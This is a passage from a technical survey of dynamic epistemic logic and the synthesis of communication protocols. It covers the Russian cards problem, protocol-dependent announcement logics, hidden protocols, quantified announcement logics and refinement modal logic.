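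One rule that meets the demand is for Anne to announce the sum of her cards modulo 7, which is the remainder when the sum is divided by 7. With 012 she announces 3. The four cards Bill doesn't hold, 0, 1, 2 and 6, add up to 9, so he can work out that Cath's card is 9 − 3 = 6. For Cath, the announcement amounts to the list 012, 046, 136, 145 and 235. This list has the same structure as the earlier one, since three hands share the card 1 and the other two have no card in common. But this rule gives Anne something to announce with every hand, and Cath can know exactly how Anne chose it.

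### A language for protocols

Wang and colleagues designed a language that can express both a protocol and its goal. The formula [π]φ means that φ holds after every run of the protocol π. Protocols consist of public announcements (!φ) and tests (?φ, "continue only if φ is true"), combined by sequence, choice and repetition. The language also treats each agent's relation as a program that steps from one world to another, so the same notation expresses knowledge and common knowledge. The protocol is a separate program, not part of the model as in other logics.

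One protocol uses repetition to create a secret bit. Bill has a single card, and Anne has one more card than Cath. Anne names two cards, exactly one of which is hers. If Bill has the other, he says so, and they share a secret bit, which is 1 if Anne has the higher card and 0 if Bill does. Cath knows that they each hold one of the two cards, but not who holds which. If Bill has neither card, they put the pair aside and Anne names another pair. Wang and colleagues wrote this protocol as a loop and verified it for any number of cards.

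As mentioned in Section 1, no algorithm can decide which formulas about repeated announcements are true in all models. Wang and colleagues proved that an algorithm can decide whether such a formula is true in a given finite model. An announcement only deletes worlds, so however long a protocol runs, it can only produce submodels of the original, and there are finitely many of these. One can therefore build a finite graph with a node for every world in every submodel. The arrows for agents stay within a submodel, while the arrows for an announcement lead to the same world in the submodel that remains afterwards. Drawing the arrows for !φ requires first checking where φ is true, but this process ends because φ is shorter than the formula being checked. Repeated announcements then correspond to paths in the graph, which existing algorithms could already check.

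The 140 deals have 2¹⁴⁰ subsets, so the proof doesn't give a fast method. Wang and colleagues left the exact complexity open. The argument applies only to public announcements, because private ones can make a model grow.

Wang and colleagues account for Cath's knowledge of the rules by adding to each announcement the condition under which the rules call for it. If the rule is "if q, say 'not p', otherwise say 'p'", anyone who knows the rule learns q on hearing "not p", so the check must treat the announcement as "q and not p".

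Knowledge of the goal is harder to model. If Cath knows that the protocol π is supposed to achieve φ, she can discard every world where it would fail. One can model this by announcing [π]φ and then checking whether π still achieves φ. But Cath may also know that π passes this second check, which may let her discard more worlds, and so on. Wang (2010), in *Epistemic modelling and protocol dynamics*, showed that no fixed number of rounds is enough. His example is the muddy children puzzle, where the protocol is to say nothing and the goal is that no child finds out whether she is dirty. For any number of rounds, there is a group of children for which the protocol passes that many rounds and fails the next. Wang's full check is the formula [(![π]φ)\*][π]φ, which means that however often someone announces that the protocol works, it still works.

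Checking a protocol is much simpler if it can be carried out and achieves its goal in every possible deal. "The protocol works" is then true in every world, so announcing it eliminates no worlds, and one ordinary check is enough. In a card game, chains of uncertainty connect all the deals, so the protocol works in every deal exactly when it is common knowledge that it works. Wang and colleagues had used this common-knowledge condition in 2009. A designer who finds a rule that works for all 35 hands Anne might hold doesn't need a separate analysis of Cath's reasoning about intentions.

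It is less clear how well these puzzles represent real protocols. In *Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Protocol Analysis*, by Dechesne, van Eijck and colleagues, a security analyst in a fictional discussion objects that such puzzles usually have a single sequence of actions, while real attacks can combine several sessions of the same protocol. Another participant doubts that real agents reason perfectly and know that the others do too. A rule that covers every deal partly answers the analyst's objection, since it has many possible runs. But Wang and colleagues assume that Cath only listens and that no two sessions overlap, so their check would miss an attack that combines sessions.

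### Why an unbiased rule needs chance

Wang and colleagues used a search program to find a rule that needs only six different announcements. The rule divides the 35 hands into six lists, and Anne announces the list that contains her hand. One list is 014, 026, 035, 136 and 245. Card 0 is in three of these hands and each of the other cards is in two, so Cath may suspect that Anne has card 0.

The sum rule has the same weakness. When Anne announces 3, Cath, who has 6, can narrow Anne's hand to 012, 145 or 235, all equally likely. For Cath, the probability that Anne has card 1 is now 2/3, and the probability that she has card 0 is 1/3. Both were 1/2 before the announcement.

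A protocol is unbiased if, in each announcement, every card is in the same number of hands. It is deterministic if Anne's hand settles what she announces. Wang and colleagues proved that no deterministic protocol with two steps, one announcement by Anne and one by Bill, is both correct and unbiased for the Russian cards problem. The proof first works out what the lists would have to look like:

- Each of the 35 hands is on exactly one list, because the protocol is deterministic.
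- Two hands on the same list share at most one card. If they shared two, they would cover only four cards, and Bill might hold the other three and be unable to choose between them.
- No pair of cards therefore occurs twice on a list. There are 21 pairs and each hand uses three, so a list has at most seven hands. Seven cards can't appear equally often in fewer than seven hands of three. Each list therefore has exactly seven hands, every pair occurs on it exactly once, and there are five lists.

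It remains to show that five such lists can't exist. Consider the lists that contain 012, 013 and 014. They are three different lists, because the pair 01 occurs only once on each. On the first, card 0 must meet each of 3, 4, 5 and 6 exactly once more, so its other two hands split these four cards into two pairs. The same is true of cards 1 and 2, and each must use a different split. The other two lists work the same way:

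| List containing | Splits to share out among its three cards |
|---|---|
| 012 | 34\|56, 35\|46, 36\|45 |
| 013 | 24\|56, 25\|46, 26\|45 |
| 014 | 23\|56, 25\|36, 26\|35 |

The pair 56 occurs in all three rows. Cards 0 and 1 can each take it only once, since otherwise 056 or 156 would appear twice, so in at least one row the third card takes it. Suppose card 2 takes it in the first row, which gives the hands 234 and 256. Then card 3 can't take 24|56 and card 4 can't take 23|56, because either would give 234 again. So one of these splits goes to card 0 and the other to card 1.

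Card 3 must take one of the other two splits in its row. Swapping the names of cards 5 and 6 exchanges these splits, so we can suppose it takes 25|46, which gives 235 and 346. Card 4 can't take 25|36, which would give 346 again, so it takes 26|35. That leaves 26|45 in the second row and 25|36 in the third, and again one goes to card 0 and the other to card 1. But in the first row, 36|45 must also go to card 0 or card 1. One already has a hand with 45 and the other has one with 36, so a hand would appear twice, which is impossible.

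Atkinson, van Ditmarsch and Roehling showed in *Avoiding bias in cards cryptography* (2009) that an unbiased protocol does exist if Anne may choose at random. Swanson and Stinson give an example in *Combinatorial Solutions Providing Improved Security for the Generalized Russian Cards Problem* (2012). It has ten lists of seven hands. Each possible hand is on exactly two lists, and Anne tosses a coin to decide which to announce. Whichever card Cath holds, four equally likely hands remain for Anne, and each of the other cards is in two of them. The announcement therefore doesn't change the probability, for Cath, that Anne has any particular card.

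Swanson and Stinson also proved that Anne needs at least six different announcements, even if she may choose at random and doesn't care what Cath learns. With only five, each list would need seven hands, which the proof above rules out.

### Other deals

In the general problem, Anne holds a cards, Bill b and Cath c. Bill can always work out Anne's hand from her list if and only if every two hands on the list have fewer than a − c cards in common. This condition connects the problem to combinatorial designs, which are collections of sets of equal size in which every t elements appear together in the same number of sets. The seven-hand lists are designs with t = 2, since every pair of cards appears in exactly one hand.

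Swanson and Stinson showed that the smallest conceivable number of announcements is possible exactly when all of Anne's possible hands can be divided into designs in which every group of a − c cards occurs together once. No such division exists for seven cards, but one does for nine, so Anne can use an unbiased deterministic rule with seven announcements if she has three cards, Bill has five and Cath has one. The impossibility result for the original puzzle is therefore specific to seven cards.

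Swanson and Stinson distinguish weak security, where Cath can't be certain who holds a card, from perfect security, where she also learns nothing about how likely each player is to hold it. Swanson (2014), in *Additional Constructions to Solve the Generalized Russian Cards Problem using Combinatorial Designs*, used a known design on 24 cards to extend perfect security from single cards to every pair of cards when Anne has eight, Bill has thirteen and Cath has three.

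Some deals need more than two announcements. *A Distributed Computing Perspective of Unconditionally Secure Information Transmission in Russian Cards* (Rajsbaum, 2020) reviews the results. Two announcements, with Anne speaking first, are never enough if c is at least a − 1. But Andrés Cordón-Franco and colleagues found solutions with four announcements for some deals in which Cath has more cards than Anne. Two announcements fail for these deals whether Anne or Bill speaks first, which refutes van Ditmarsch's 2002 conjecture that two are enough whenever Anne and Bill can exchange their hands safely.

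Rajsbaum treats the problem as graph colouring. Each of Anne's possible hands is a point, and a line joins two hands if Bill might be unable to tell them apart. Anne announces the colour of her hand. Bill always learns her hand if and only if joined hands have different colours, which takes six colours in the original puzzle. Cath stays ignorant only if enough of the hands she considers possible have the same colour.

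Two colours are enough if Bill only needs to learn one of Anne's cards. If he holds 345, he considers four hands possible for Anne: 012, 016, 026 and 126. Any three of these have a card in common, so he learns a card as soon as he can rule out one hand. Rajsbaum found a two-colouring of the 35 hands that always lets Bill rule out a hand, while Cath still can't tell who holds any of the other cards. Anne can therefore use a one-bit public message to tell Bill one of her cards in secret, although she doesn't know which card he learns.

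## 2005 to 2019: logics in which protocols are part of the model

The puzzles in the last section are hard only because the rules restrict what the players may do. If Anne could whisper to Bill, or the muddy children could tell each other "you are dirty", there would be nothing to solve. The standard logic of public announcements leaves out such restrictions, because it assumes that somebody can announce any true statement. In 2005 van Benthem dropped this assumption. He considered collections of epistemic states in which people may make an announcement only if the resulting state is also in the collection, and asked for a complete set of laws that hold in all such collections.

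Restrictions on which events can occur matter for planning because they determine which states of knowledge can be reached. Hoshi (2009), in *Epistemic Dynamics and Protocol Information*, gave the example of two colleagues who come back from lunch and find a playing card face down on the desk. Either of them can learn what it is by turning it over. But if one looks at the card and puts it back in the deck, the other may have to ask him what it was, and then he will know that she knows. Whether she can learn the card without his noticing depends on which events are still possible, which Hoshi called protocol information.

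### When a true statement may not be made

A statement A is "available" if somebody can truthfully announce it now and the rules of the conversation permit it. Logicians write this as ⟨A⟩⊤, and they write ⟨A⟩φ for "A is available, and φ will be true once somebody announces A". In the standard logic, every true statement is available, but when the rules restrict what people can announce, a true statement may not be.

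This changes what people learn from a message. The following example simplifies one from van Benthem, Gerbrandy and colleagues (2008), in *Merging Frameworks for Interaction*, who answered the 2005 question:

1. As in section 1, a student can't tell world 1, where she passed her exam, from world 0, where she failed. The statement m, "the marking is finished", is true in both, and she knows it.
2. There are two possible protocols. Under the first, the examiner may say m to any student. Under the second, he may say it only to students who have passed.
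3. He says m. Under the first protocol both worlds remain, and she learns nothing. Under the second he couldn't have said it in world 0, so only world 1 remains and she knows that she passed.

The standard law for knowledge gets the second case wrong. According to that law, she will know p ("I passed") after hearing m only if she already knows "if m is true, p will be true after m". She doesn't know this, because in world 0 m is true and p is false. What she does know is "if m is available, p will be true after m". Van Benthem had already suggested in 2005 that the law should mention availability, and the version from 2008 is

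⟨A⟩K_a φ ↔ ⟨A⟩⊤ ∧ K_a(⟨A⟩⊤ → ⟨A⟩φ).

There is also an intermediate version, for protocols that are the same in every world:

| What people may say | Announcing A is possible and leaves a knowing φ exactly when |
|---|---|
| Anything true | A is true, and a knows that if A is true, φ will hold after A |
| The same restrictions in every world | A is available, and a knows that if A is true, φ will hold after A |
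| Restrictions that may differ between worlds | A is available, and a knows that if A is available, φ will hold after A |

Restricting which announcements are available removes two conveniences of the standard logic. First, section 1's method of calculating backwards to the present state no longer works, because the calculation can end in the question of whether an announcement A is available, which the facts and the agents' knowledge don't always settle. Second, two announcements in a row can no longer always be replaced by a single longer one. In the standard logic, saying P and then Q has the same effect as saying "P is true, and Q would be true after P", so a planner with a free choice of public announcements never needs more than one. But if it is impolite to say everything at the beginning, the longer statement may not be available, and she then has to look for a sequence.

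### A protocol as a set of permitted sequences

Van Benthem and colleagues defined a protocol as a set of finite sequences of events. The set must also contain every initial part of each sequence, so a protocol that permits "P, then Q" also permits P alone. The events can be public announcements or events from any event model.

A starting state and a protocol generate a tree for each starting world. Each point on a tree is a history, made up of the starting world and the events that have happened since. A history belongs to the tree if the protocol permits its sequence of events in that world and each event's precondition was true when the event occurred. Product update determines which histories each agent can't tell apart. The histories at level n of all the trees therefore form the epistemic state after n events.

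Suppose the protocol permits only P, "P, then Q" and "P, then R", and that P and R are both true. Nobody can say R first, but R is permitted once somebody has said P.

A protocol is uniform if it permits the same sequences in every world, which makes it common knowledge. In a state-dependent protocol, such as the examiner's second protocol, each world has its own set of permitted sequences. Preconditions can express some of the same restrictions. In section 1, the telephone call had the precondition that the candidate had passed, which is in effect a rule about whom the examiner calls.

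Van Benthem and colleagues gave a complete set of laws for announcements under state-dependent protocols. They also proved that satisfiability is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether a formula is true in some state under some protocol. For uniform protocols, they added the law that if an announcement A is available in one world, it is available at the same stage in every world where A is true. They expected this version to be decidable too but didn't have a proof.

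They also compared these trees with the temporal logics of knowledge from section 2, which start from a complete set of possible histories. Not every such set comes from a protocol in the new sense. Those generated by a uniform protocol all have five properties:

- Events leave the plain facts unchanged. This condition disappears if the event models have postconditions.
- Agents never confuse histories of different lengths, as if they all saw a common clock.
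- Agents have perfect recall, so if they could tell two histories apart, they still can after further events.
- There are no miracles. If an agent can't tell two histories apart, and she failed to tell two events apart in a related situation, she still can't tell the histories apart after those events.
- Related histories that are bisimilar permit the same events.

Conversely, any set of histories with these properties comes from a uniform protocol, provided that each event can follow only finitely many histories of a given length. For state-dependent protocols, the first four properties are enough, even without this finiteness condition. This description doesn't fit the robot from section 2 that remembers only its current sensor reading, or networks without a common clock.

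The clock affects the coordinated attack problem. Van Benthem and colleagues modelled an unreliable messenger with three events: a message arrives, it gets lost, or nobody sends one. The sender can't tell the first two apart, and the receiver can't tell the last two apart. A chain of these uncertainties always leads to the case in which nobody sent a message, so no plain fact can become common knowledge, as in section 2.

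However, common knowledge of ignorance can disappear. Suppose it is common knowledge that the receiver doesn't know p, and the sender then has a chance to send p. Even if he sends nothing, the receiver can't rule out that he sent p and thinks it may have arrived. So it is no longer common knowledge that she doesn't know p. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues had proved a stronger result in 1995, that common knowledge doesn't change at all, but they assumed that an agent who receives nothing also doesn't know that there could have been a message.

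### Announcing a new protocol

In these models the protocol is in place before anybody speaks. Wang wanted to describe how it is established. In the muddy children puzzle, each child knows that she can truthfully say whether her neighbour is dirty, but the father has told the children to talk only about themselves. Knowing that one can carry out a protocol is different from knowing that it is the one to follow. Wang therefore developed three logics in which somebody announces the protocol and may later announce another. The formula [!π]φ means that φ holds after the protocol π is announced.

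To evaluate such a formula, one keeps track of the part of the protocol that remains. Suppose the protocol is "*a* then *c*, or *b* then *d*", and that both *c* and *d* are physically possible after *a*. After *a*, the protocol permits only *c*. If somebody then announces the protocol "*c* or *d*", *d* is permitted too, because the new protocol replaces the old one.

The second logic adds knowledge and the idea that a protocol can give a message its meaning. Wang's example is a businessman who asks for something and hears "we will see". If people may say this whatever the answer is, he learns nothing. But if he knows that his partner is following the protocol "if the answer is no, say 'we will see'", he can infer from the same words that the answer is no. He hears only the words and can't observe the test "if the answer is no", so the logic uses the current protocol to determine which facts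 are compatible with the words. He can then discard the worlds where the facts are different.

The first two logics can't describe private events or changes of protocol that only some agents notice, and their protocols can't contain tests of what an agent knows. The third logic allows such tests, for example "if you know p, do a", and starting states in which the agents are unsure about the protocol. It represents protocols as automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions, so it can also describe branching protocols such as strategies in games.

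Wang proved that all three logics can be translated into propositional dynamic logic, an older logic of programs. They therefore add no expressive power, although he conjectured that they can express some things much more briefly. None of them covers a protocol that includes announcing another protocol, as when one person asks a second to ask a third to do something.

### Protocols that only some people know

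In the examiner's second protocol, the student doesn't know which world she is in, but she knows the rule that he may say m if and only if she passed. *Hidden Protocols* (van Ditmarsch, Ghosh and colleagues, 2013) covers cases where agents may not know the rule itself. One example takes place in a café in the 1950s, when "musical" was a code word for "gay". Kate, who is gay, tells Jane and Ann that she is musical and likes the voice of the singer Kathleen Ferrier. Jane, who is also gay, understands at once that Kate is gay, but Ann, who doesn't know the code, learns only about Kate's taste in music.

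The basic tool is an expectation model, an epistemic state in which each world comes with the sequences of actions that agents expect to observe there. When agents observe something, they delete the worlds where no expected sequence begins that way, and in the other worlds they keep the rest of each matching sequence. For example, people in the Netherlands often greet each other with three kisses, while elsewhere in Europe two are usual. Someone who doesn't know whether Simon has a Dutch background can tell that he does after a third kiss. If he stops at two, the model still contains both worlds, because two kisses are also the beginning of three. She could learn from his stopping only in a model that counts stopping as an observation.

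Van Ditmarsch and colleagues represented uncertainty about the rules with a separate protocol model, and combined it with an epistemic state to give an expectation model. A small version of the café shows the effect. There are four worlds, depending on whether Kate is gay and whether she is speaking in code:

| | In code | Not in code |
|---|---|---|
| Kate is gay | May say "I am musical" | May say "I am musical" |
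| Kate is not gay | Doesn't say it | May say "I am musical" |

When Kate says it, the bottom left world disappears. Jane knows that Kate is speaking in code, so only the top left world remains for her, and she knows that Kate is gay. Ann doesn't know whether it is code. Three worlds remain for her, and in one of them Kate isn't gay.

Ann is more aware in this model than in the story. The model's relations are those of S5, so she can't rule out the actual world and has to consider it possible that Kate is speaking in code. If Ann has never thought of a code, she has a false belief about the protocol, and modelling that belief requires a logic of belief such as KD45.

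### Lists and rules

A protocol defined by a list of permitted sequences is called extensional, as in the title of Rodenhäuser's *A logic for extensional protocols* (2012). People more often state a protocol as a few rules, such as "if you know whether you are dirty, say so", and this kind is called intensional. Van Lee, Rendsvig and van Wijk studied a class of intensional protocols, which they called "DEL dynamical systems", in *Intensional Protocols for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2019). They characterised the temporal models that these systems can generate and used the result to compare the systems with extensional protocols.

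A protocol written as a rule is finite and works from many starting states. The muddy children can follow the same rule whether there are three of them or thirty, and the father doesn't have to foresee how the conversation will go. A protocol written as a list of action sequences may be infinite, so it still needs a short description. Wang and van Ditmarsch and colleagues used regular expressions, which build sequences from single actions through order, choice and repetition.

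Lists are better for restrictions that depend on the past. "Say p twice, then stop" is easy to write as a list, but a rule that tests only the current epistemic state can't express it. The first announcement makes p common knowledge, so the second leaves the state unchanged. The rule therefore gives the speaker the same instruction after both, and she either never makes the second announcement or never stops. For the rule to work, the state would have to include a fact that changes with each announcement to keep count.

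A rule can require people to act, whereas a list of sequences only permits them to. If every child who knows whether she is dirty has to say so, the children can infer from silence that none of them knows. They learn nothing from a pause under a list, because a list allows the conversation to stop partway through any of its sequences. A list can have the same effect as the rule if silence is treated as an event whose precondition is that no child knows.

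### From a protocol to a goal

One can use any of these systems to work out what the agents will know under a given protocol, or to ask whether some permitted sequence leads to a goal. Van Benthem and colleagues wrote Fφ for "φ is true at some point in the future", so a sequence leading to a goal φ exists exactly when Fφ is true at the start. The protocol then serves as the list of actions in a planning problem, but someone still has to supply it.

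The satisfiability algorithm seems to go further, since the proof behind it constructs a protocol that makes a given formula true. Given the formula "p is true, a doesn't know p, and after m she knows p", it could produce something like the examiner's second protocol. But it also chooses the starting state, whereas a planner has to work from a given one. The formula must also already name the announcement m, so the method doesn't help anyone who is trying to find out what to announce.

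Van Benthem and colleagues showed what agents can achieve through honest communication, a type of protocol in which they announce only what at least one of them knows. Honest announcements never remove a world that every member of the group considers possible, so these worlds limit what the group can learn by talking. In a finite model, two agents can reach this limit by taking turns to say everything they know, if they merge duplicate worlds along the way. In 2007 Jelle Gerbrandy showed that this can fail with more than two agents. The synthesis question of which announcement protocols always turn distributed knowledge into common knowledge was still open in 2008.

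Van Ditmarsch and colleagues deliberately treated protocols as "given by nature" and didn't ask who designs them or how people come to agree on them. A later work on the same theme, *On simple expectations and observations of intelligent agents* (2023), is a study of computational complexity. A designer can use such results to judge how much computation it takes to reason about a candidate protocol, but she still needs a way to find candidates. The automata-based methods mentioned in section 1 can construct a protocol for a goal if somebody has specified the possible events.

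## Asking whether any announcement or action would do, from 2008

In the logics described so far, you have to name an announcement before you can check what it achieves. Balbiani, Baltag and colleagues (2008), in *‘Knowable’ as ‘known after an announcement’*, removed this requirement by adding an operator for "there is an announcement after which φ", written here as ⟨!⟩φ. The examiner's problem from section 1 then becomes whether ⟨!⟩K_a p is true. Their system, arbitrary public announcement logic, again assumes that somebody can announce any true statement.

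### Some announcement or other

The formula ⟨!⟩φ is true at a world w if and only if there is a statement ψ that meets three conditions:

- ψ is true at w.
- ψ contains only plain facts, "and", "or", "not" and "knows that".
- φ is true at w once the worlds where ψ is false are gone.

The limit on what ψ may contain prevents a circular definition. If ψ could contain ⟨!⟩, then ⟨!⟩φ would be one of the statements to try, and finding out whether it is true would require already knowing whether it is true. Statements about the effects of particular announcements would not cause this circularity, because section 1's method of calculating backwards turns them into statements about present knowledge.

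Balbiani and colleagues rejected letting the operator range over every way of deleting worlds, because different goals would then be reachable in bisimilar states. Suppose the goal is that a knows p and b doesn't know that she does, K_a p ∧ ¬K_b K_a p. In section 1's row of worlds 0, 1, 1′, 0′, with b in the examiner's place, deleting only world 0 would achieve this at world 1. There a would know p, but b would still consider 1′ possible, where a doesn't know p. However, 0 and 0′ satisfy the same statements about knowledge, so no announcement can delete one without the other.

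As section 1 showed, no announcement achieves this goal in the two-world version of the state, but adding a second fact q can help. The state then has four worlds, 11, 10, 01 and 00, where the first digit shows whether p is true and the second whether q is. The actual world is 10. Agent a knows whether q is true but not whether p is, so she cannot tell 10 from 00 or 11 from 01. Agent b knows whether p is true but not whether q is, so he cannot tell 10 from 11 or 00 from 01.

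Announcing "p or q" deletes only 00. At 10, a then knows p, but b still considers 11 possible, and at 11 a wouldn't know p because she couldn't tell 11 from 01. So ⟨!⟩(K_a p ∧ ¬K_b K_a p) is true at 10.

The two-world and four-world states satisfy the same formulas about knowledge that don't mention q, but the goal is reachable in only one of them. So a planner who checks only what the agents know about p can't tell whether the goal is reachable. Checking more facts doesn't solve the problem, because there may always be another she hasn't checked.

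Barteld Kooi found a similar example that needs only the fact p. It extends the row 0, 1, 1′, 0′ with more mirror images and makes p true at the far end. Agent a knows p only there, so a statement can identify each world by its distance from that end. An announcement can therefore keep only 1, 1′ and 0′, which achieves the goal. The longer the row, the more deeply the announced statement has to nest "knows that", so a planner can't limit the search to statements of a fixed modal depth either.

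With a single S5 agent, none of this can happen. Suppose φ and χ are statements about plain facts, and M_a φ means that agent a considers φ possible. Some announcement can make agent a know φ while still considering χ possible if and only if φ ∧ M_a(φ ∧ χ) is true now. In that case, announcing φ is enough. Balbiani and colleagues used laws of this kind to eliminate ⟨!⟩ from every single-agent formula.

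### What can come to be known

The title of the 2008 paper refers to a puzzle about whether every truth can be known. *Logics for knowability* connects this idea with anti-realism, a philosophical position on which there are no true but unknowable propositions. Frederic Fitch published an argument in 1963 that makes trouble for it:

1. Suppose every truth can be known.
2. Suppose also that p is true and nobody knows it. Then "p is true and nobody knows it" is another truth.
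3. So somebody could know this second truth. But anyone who knew it would know p, which would make it false.
4. So if every truth can be known, somebody already knows every truth.

In 2004 van Benthem suggested reading "can be known" as "known after some announcement". On this reading, a statement φ is knowable if φ → ⟨!⟩K_a φ is true in every state. Successful statements are knowable because one can announce them, but the Moore sentence is not knowable.

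Neil Tennant had proposed restricting the claim in step 1 to statements that somebody can know without contradiction. Van Benthem showed that this restriction isn't enough for knowability by announcement. An agent can know "p is true and I don't know q" in some states. But suppose that p and q are both true, and that she knows only that they are either both true or both false. The statement is then true, but any announcement that teaches her p also teaches her q. Balbiani and colleagues left open which statements are knowable.

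A weaker claim does hold in S5. For every φ, some announcement lets a know whether φ is true (⟨!⟩(K_a φ ∨ K_a ¬φ)). Announcing the truth value of every plain fact in φ is enough. The remaining worlds all agree on these facts, so nobody is uncertain about anything that affects whether φ is true. So φ is true in all of them or in none, and a knows which.

She learns whether φ is true after the announcement, which may differ from whether it was true before. With the Moore sentence, she learns p, so she knows that the sentence is now false. The method also reveals all the relevant facts to everyone, which makes it useless for keeping secrets. For example, it would settle whether Cath knows who holds card 0 by revealing to her who holds it.

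The announcement that works can differ from state to state. To let agent a know whether p is true, one announces "p" where p is true and "not p" where it is false. No single statement would work in every state, because it would have to be true in all of them, and then nobody would learn anything from it.

### Searching for an announcement

A program can determine whether a suitable announcement exists for a given finite state. It first finds which worlds are bisimilar, because a statement can separate two worlds of a finite state exactly when they aren't bisimilar. It then tries every set of worlds that contains the actual one and doesn't separate bisimilar worlds. In the four-world example there are eight such sets, and the only one that achieves the goal is the set of all worlds except 00. The program doesn't have to try sequences of announcements, for the reason given in section 4.

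The number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of worlds, but the program can try them one at a time. The problem is PSPACE-complete, like verification for event models.

A designer may ask the more general question of whether a suitable announcement exists in every state where b knows p and a doesn't. Answering it means deciding whether a formula is valid, and no algorithm can do this for every formula when there are two or more agents. Tim French and van Ditmarsch proved this in 2008 using a tiling problem, which is to decide whether copies of given tiles can cover an infinite plane with matching edges. *The Undecidability of Quantified Announcements* (2024) covers this logic and two related ones, and corrects an error in an earlier published proof.

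The logic may have no finite proof system. Balbiani and colleagues proposed one, but van Ditmarsch reports that it was incorrect. The system that replaced it has a rule with infinitely many premises. To conclude that φ holds after every announcement, one must first prove that it holds after each possible announcement. Whether a finite system exists was still open in 2020. No such system exists if the language also includes common knowledge, which follows from the theorem in the title of *Satisfiability of Arbitrary Public Announcement Logic with Common Knowledge is Σ¹₁-hard* (2023).

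Restricting what people may announce is one way to recover decidability. *Satisfiability of Quantified Boolean Announcements* (2022) gives an algorithm for the case where ψ must be Boolean, meaning it contains only plain facts, "and", "or" and "not". Its logic was the first with an operator for "some announcement" to be shown decidable. The algorithm can't just search through finite states, because some formulas are true only in infinite ones. The goal in the four-world example is still reachable, since "p or q" is Boolean. The goal in Kooi's row is unreachable, because the only informative Boolean announcement is p, and b would then know that a knows it.

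Positive statements may also contain "knows that", but not "doesn't know that", so they include all the Boolean statements but not the full language. Van Ditmarsch wrote in 2020 that the logic of positive announcements appeared to be decidable, but the 2022 work on Boolean announcements still listed this as something to be proved.

A planner limited to positive statements may need more than one. Announcing "a knows p" and then "b knows q" has the same effect as announcing "a knows p, and b knows that either a doesn't know p or q is true". The combined statement contains "a doesn't know p", so it isn't positive in form. *Positive Announcements* (2018) shows that in general, no single positive statement can replace such a sequence.

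### Who makes the announcement

The operator ⟨!⟩ doesn't specify who makes the announcement. In the four-world example, neither a nor b can announce "p or q" with the desired effect. Agent a doesn't know that it is true. Agent b does, but if he announces it, everyone also learns that he knows it. He doesn't know it at 00 or 01, so both worlds are removed, just as if he had announced "p". An agent can announce only what she knows, so if she removes a world, she also removes every world she can't distinguish from it. *No Finite Model Property for Logics of Quantified Announcements* (2021) gives a similar example.

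Thomas Ågotnes and colleagues introduced two operators that take the speakers into account. In group announcement logic, ⟨!G⟩φ means that the members of group G can simultaneously each announce something they know, while everyone else stays silent, so that φ is true afterwards. In coalition announcement logic, the group must have announcements that make φ true whatever the others say at the same time.

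The table shows what different speakers can achieve in the four-world state, where p is true and q is false:

| Goal | An outsider who knows everything | b, if a stays silent | b, whatever a says | a and b together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a knows p | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| a knows p, and b knows that q is false | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| a knows p, and b doesn't know whether q is true | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
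| a knows p, and b doesn't know that she does | Yes | No | No | No |

The two logics differ in the third row. If b tells a that p is true and she says nothing, he still doesn't know whether q is true. But she can say "q is false" at the same moment, and he can't stop her. In the last row, even a joint announcement fails. Nothing a says can remove 00, because she can't distinguish it from the actual world, and b can remove 00 only by also removing 01.

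Whether the others speak at the same moment or afterwards also matters. Logicians had conjectured that the two cases were equivalent, but an announcement can erase a difference that the others need. Suppose p is true at two worlds, b knows p at only one of them, and nothing else distinguishes them. Somebody can separate these worlds by saying whether b knows p. After p is announced, b knows it at both worlds, and no statement can separate them any more.

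With group announcements, one can express the Russian cards problem without naming a specific announcement. Let φ mean that Anne and Bill know each other's cards, and let ψ mean that Cath is ignorant. Then ψ → ⟨!{Anne, Bill}⟩(φ ∧ ψ) means that if Cath is ignorant now, Anne and Bill can learn each other's cards and leave her ignorant. The formula covers whole conversations, because any sequence of announcements by members of a group has the same effect as some joint announcement.

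Both logics are undecidable when there are several agents, but checking whether a formula holds in a given finite state takes only polynomial memory. Neither operator guarantees that the speakers can choose the right announcements, since an agent may know that one of her announcements would work without knowing which.

### One action for every starting state

Private events can achieve goals that no announcement can. In the two-world state, a can learn that p is true from a telephone call that b may suspect, without b learning that a knows. Hales therefore studied an operator ⟨⊗⟩, where ⟨⊗⟩φ means "there is an event model after which φ holds". The events may have any preconditions but can't change the plain facts.

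One might expect a question about so many possible actions to be harder than one about announcements, but it is easier. In 2013 Hales proved that one can eliminate ⟨⊗⟩ from every formula, which makes the logic decidable. The proof also solves a strong form of the synthesis problem. Van Ditmarsch distinguishes two forms:

- Local synthesis starts from a goal and a particular state, and looks for an action that achieves the goal there.
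- Global synthesis starts from the goal alone, and looks for one action that achieves it in every state where any action can.

Global synthesis is impossible with public announcements, since no single announcement always lets agent a know whether p is true. Hales showed that it is always possible with event models.

Galimullin and Kuijer (2023), in *Quantification in Dynamic Epistemic Logic Day 5*, offer an explanation for why the larger class is easier. If an agent can do nothing, φ is achievable exactly when it is already true, and if she can do everything, φ is always achievable. Both cases are trivial, and the difficult ones lie in between. Event models without factual change are close enough to the second case for simple laws to describe what they can achieve.

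These laws come from refinement modal logic, which leaves out actions and considers only the states they can lead to. In a refinement, every step an agent can take in the new state must have a matching step in the old one, but some of the old steps may disappear. Bisimilar states must match in both directions. Product update always gives a refinement, because each new world (w, e) can be traced back to w.

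Conversely, every refinement of a finite state is the result of some event model. Its events are the worlds of the refinement, with the same relations between them for each agent. Each event's precondition is a statement that picks out the old worlds that event matches. So one can ask whether the state has a refinement in which the goal is true, instead of searching for an action. *Refinement Modal Logic* (2012) gives a simple set of laws for answering this question.

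The basic version of this logic places no conditions on the agents' relations, so it describes belief better than knowledge, and the formulas below use B_a. Its main law, for one agent and two possibilities, is

⟨⊗⟩(M_a φ₁ ∧ M_a φ₂ ∧ B_a ψ) ↔ M_a⟨⊗⟩(φ₁ ∧ ψ) ∧ M_a⟨⊗⟩(φ₂ ∧ ψ).

On the left, some action makes agent a believe ψ while considering both φ₁ and φ₂ possible. On the right, she already considers possible a world where some action achieves φ₁ and ψ, and a world where some action achieves φ₂ and ψ. These may be different actions, but an event model can combine them because a may be unsure which event is taking place. A public announcement is the same in every world, so it can't be tailored to each one.

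The other laws are simpler. A plain fact can be true after an action only if it was true before, and an action can achieve "φ or ψ" only if some action can achieve one of the two. Applying the laws repeatedly moves ⟨⊗⟩ inwards until it disappears.

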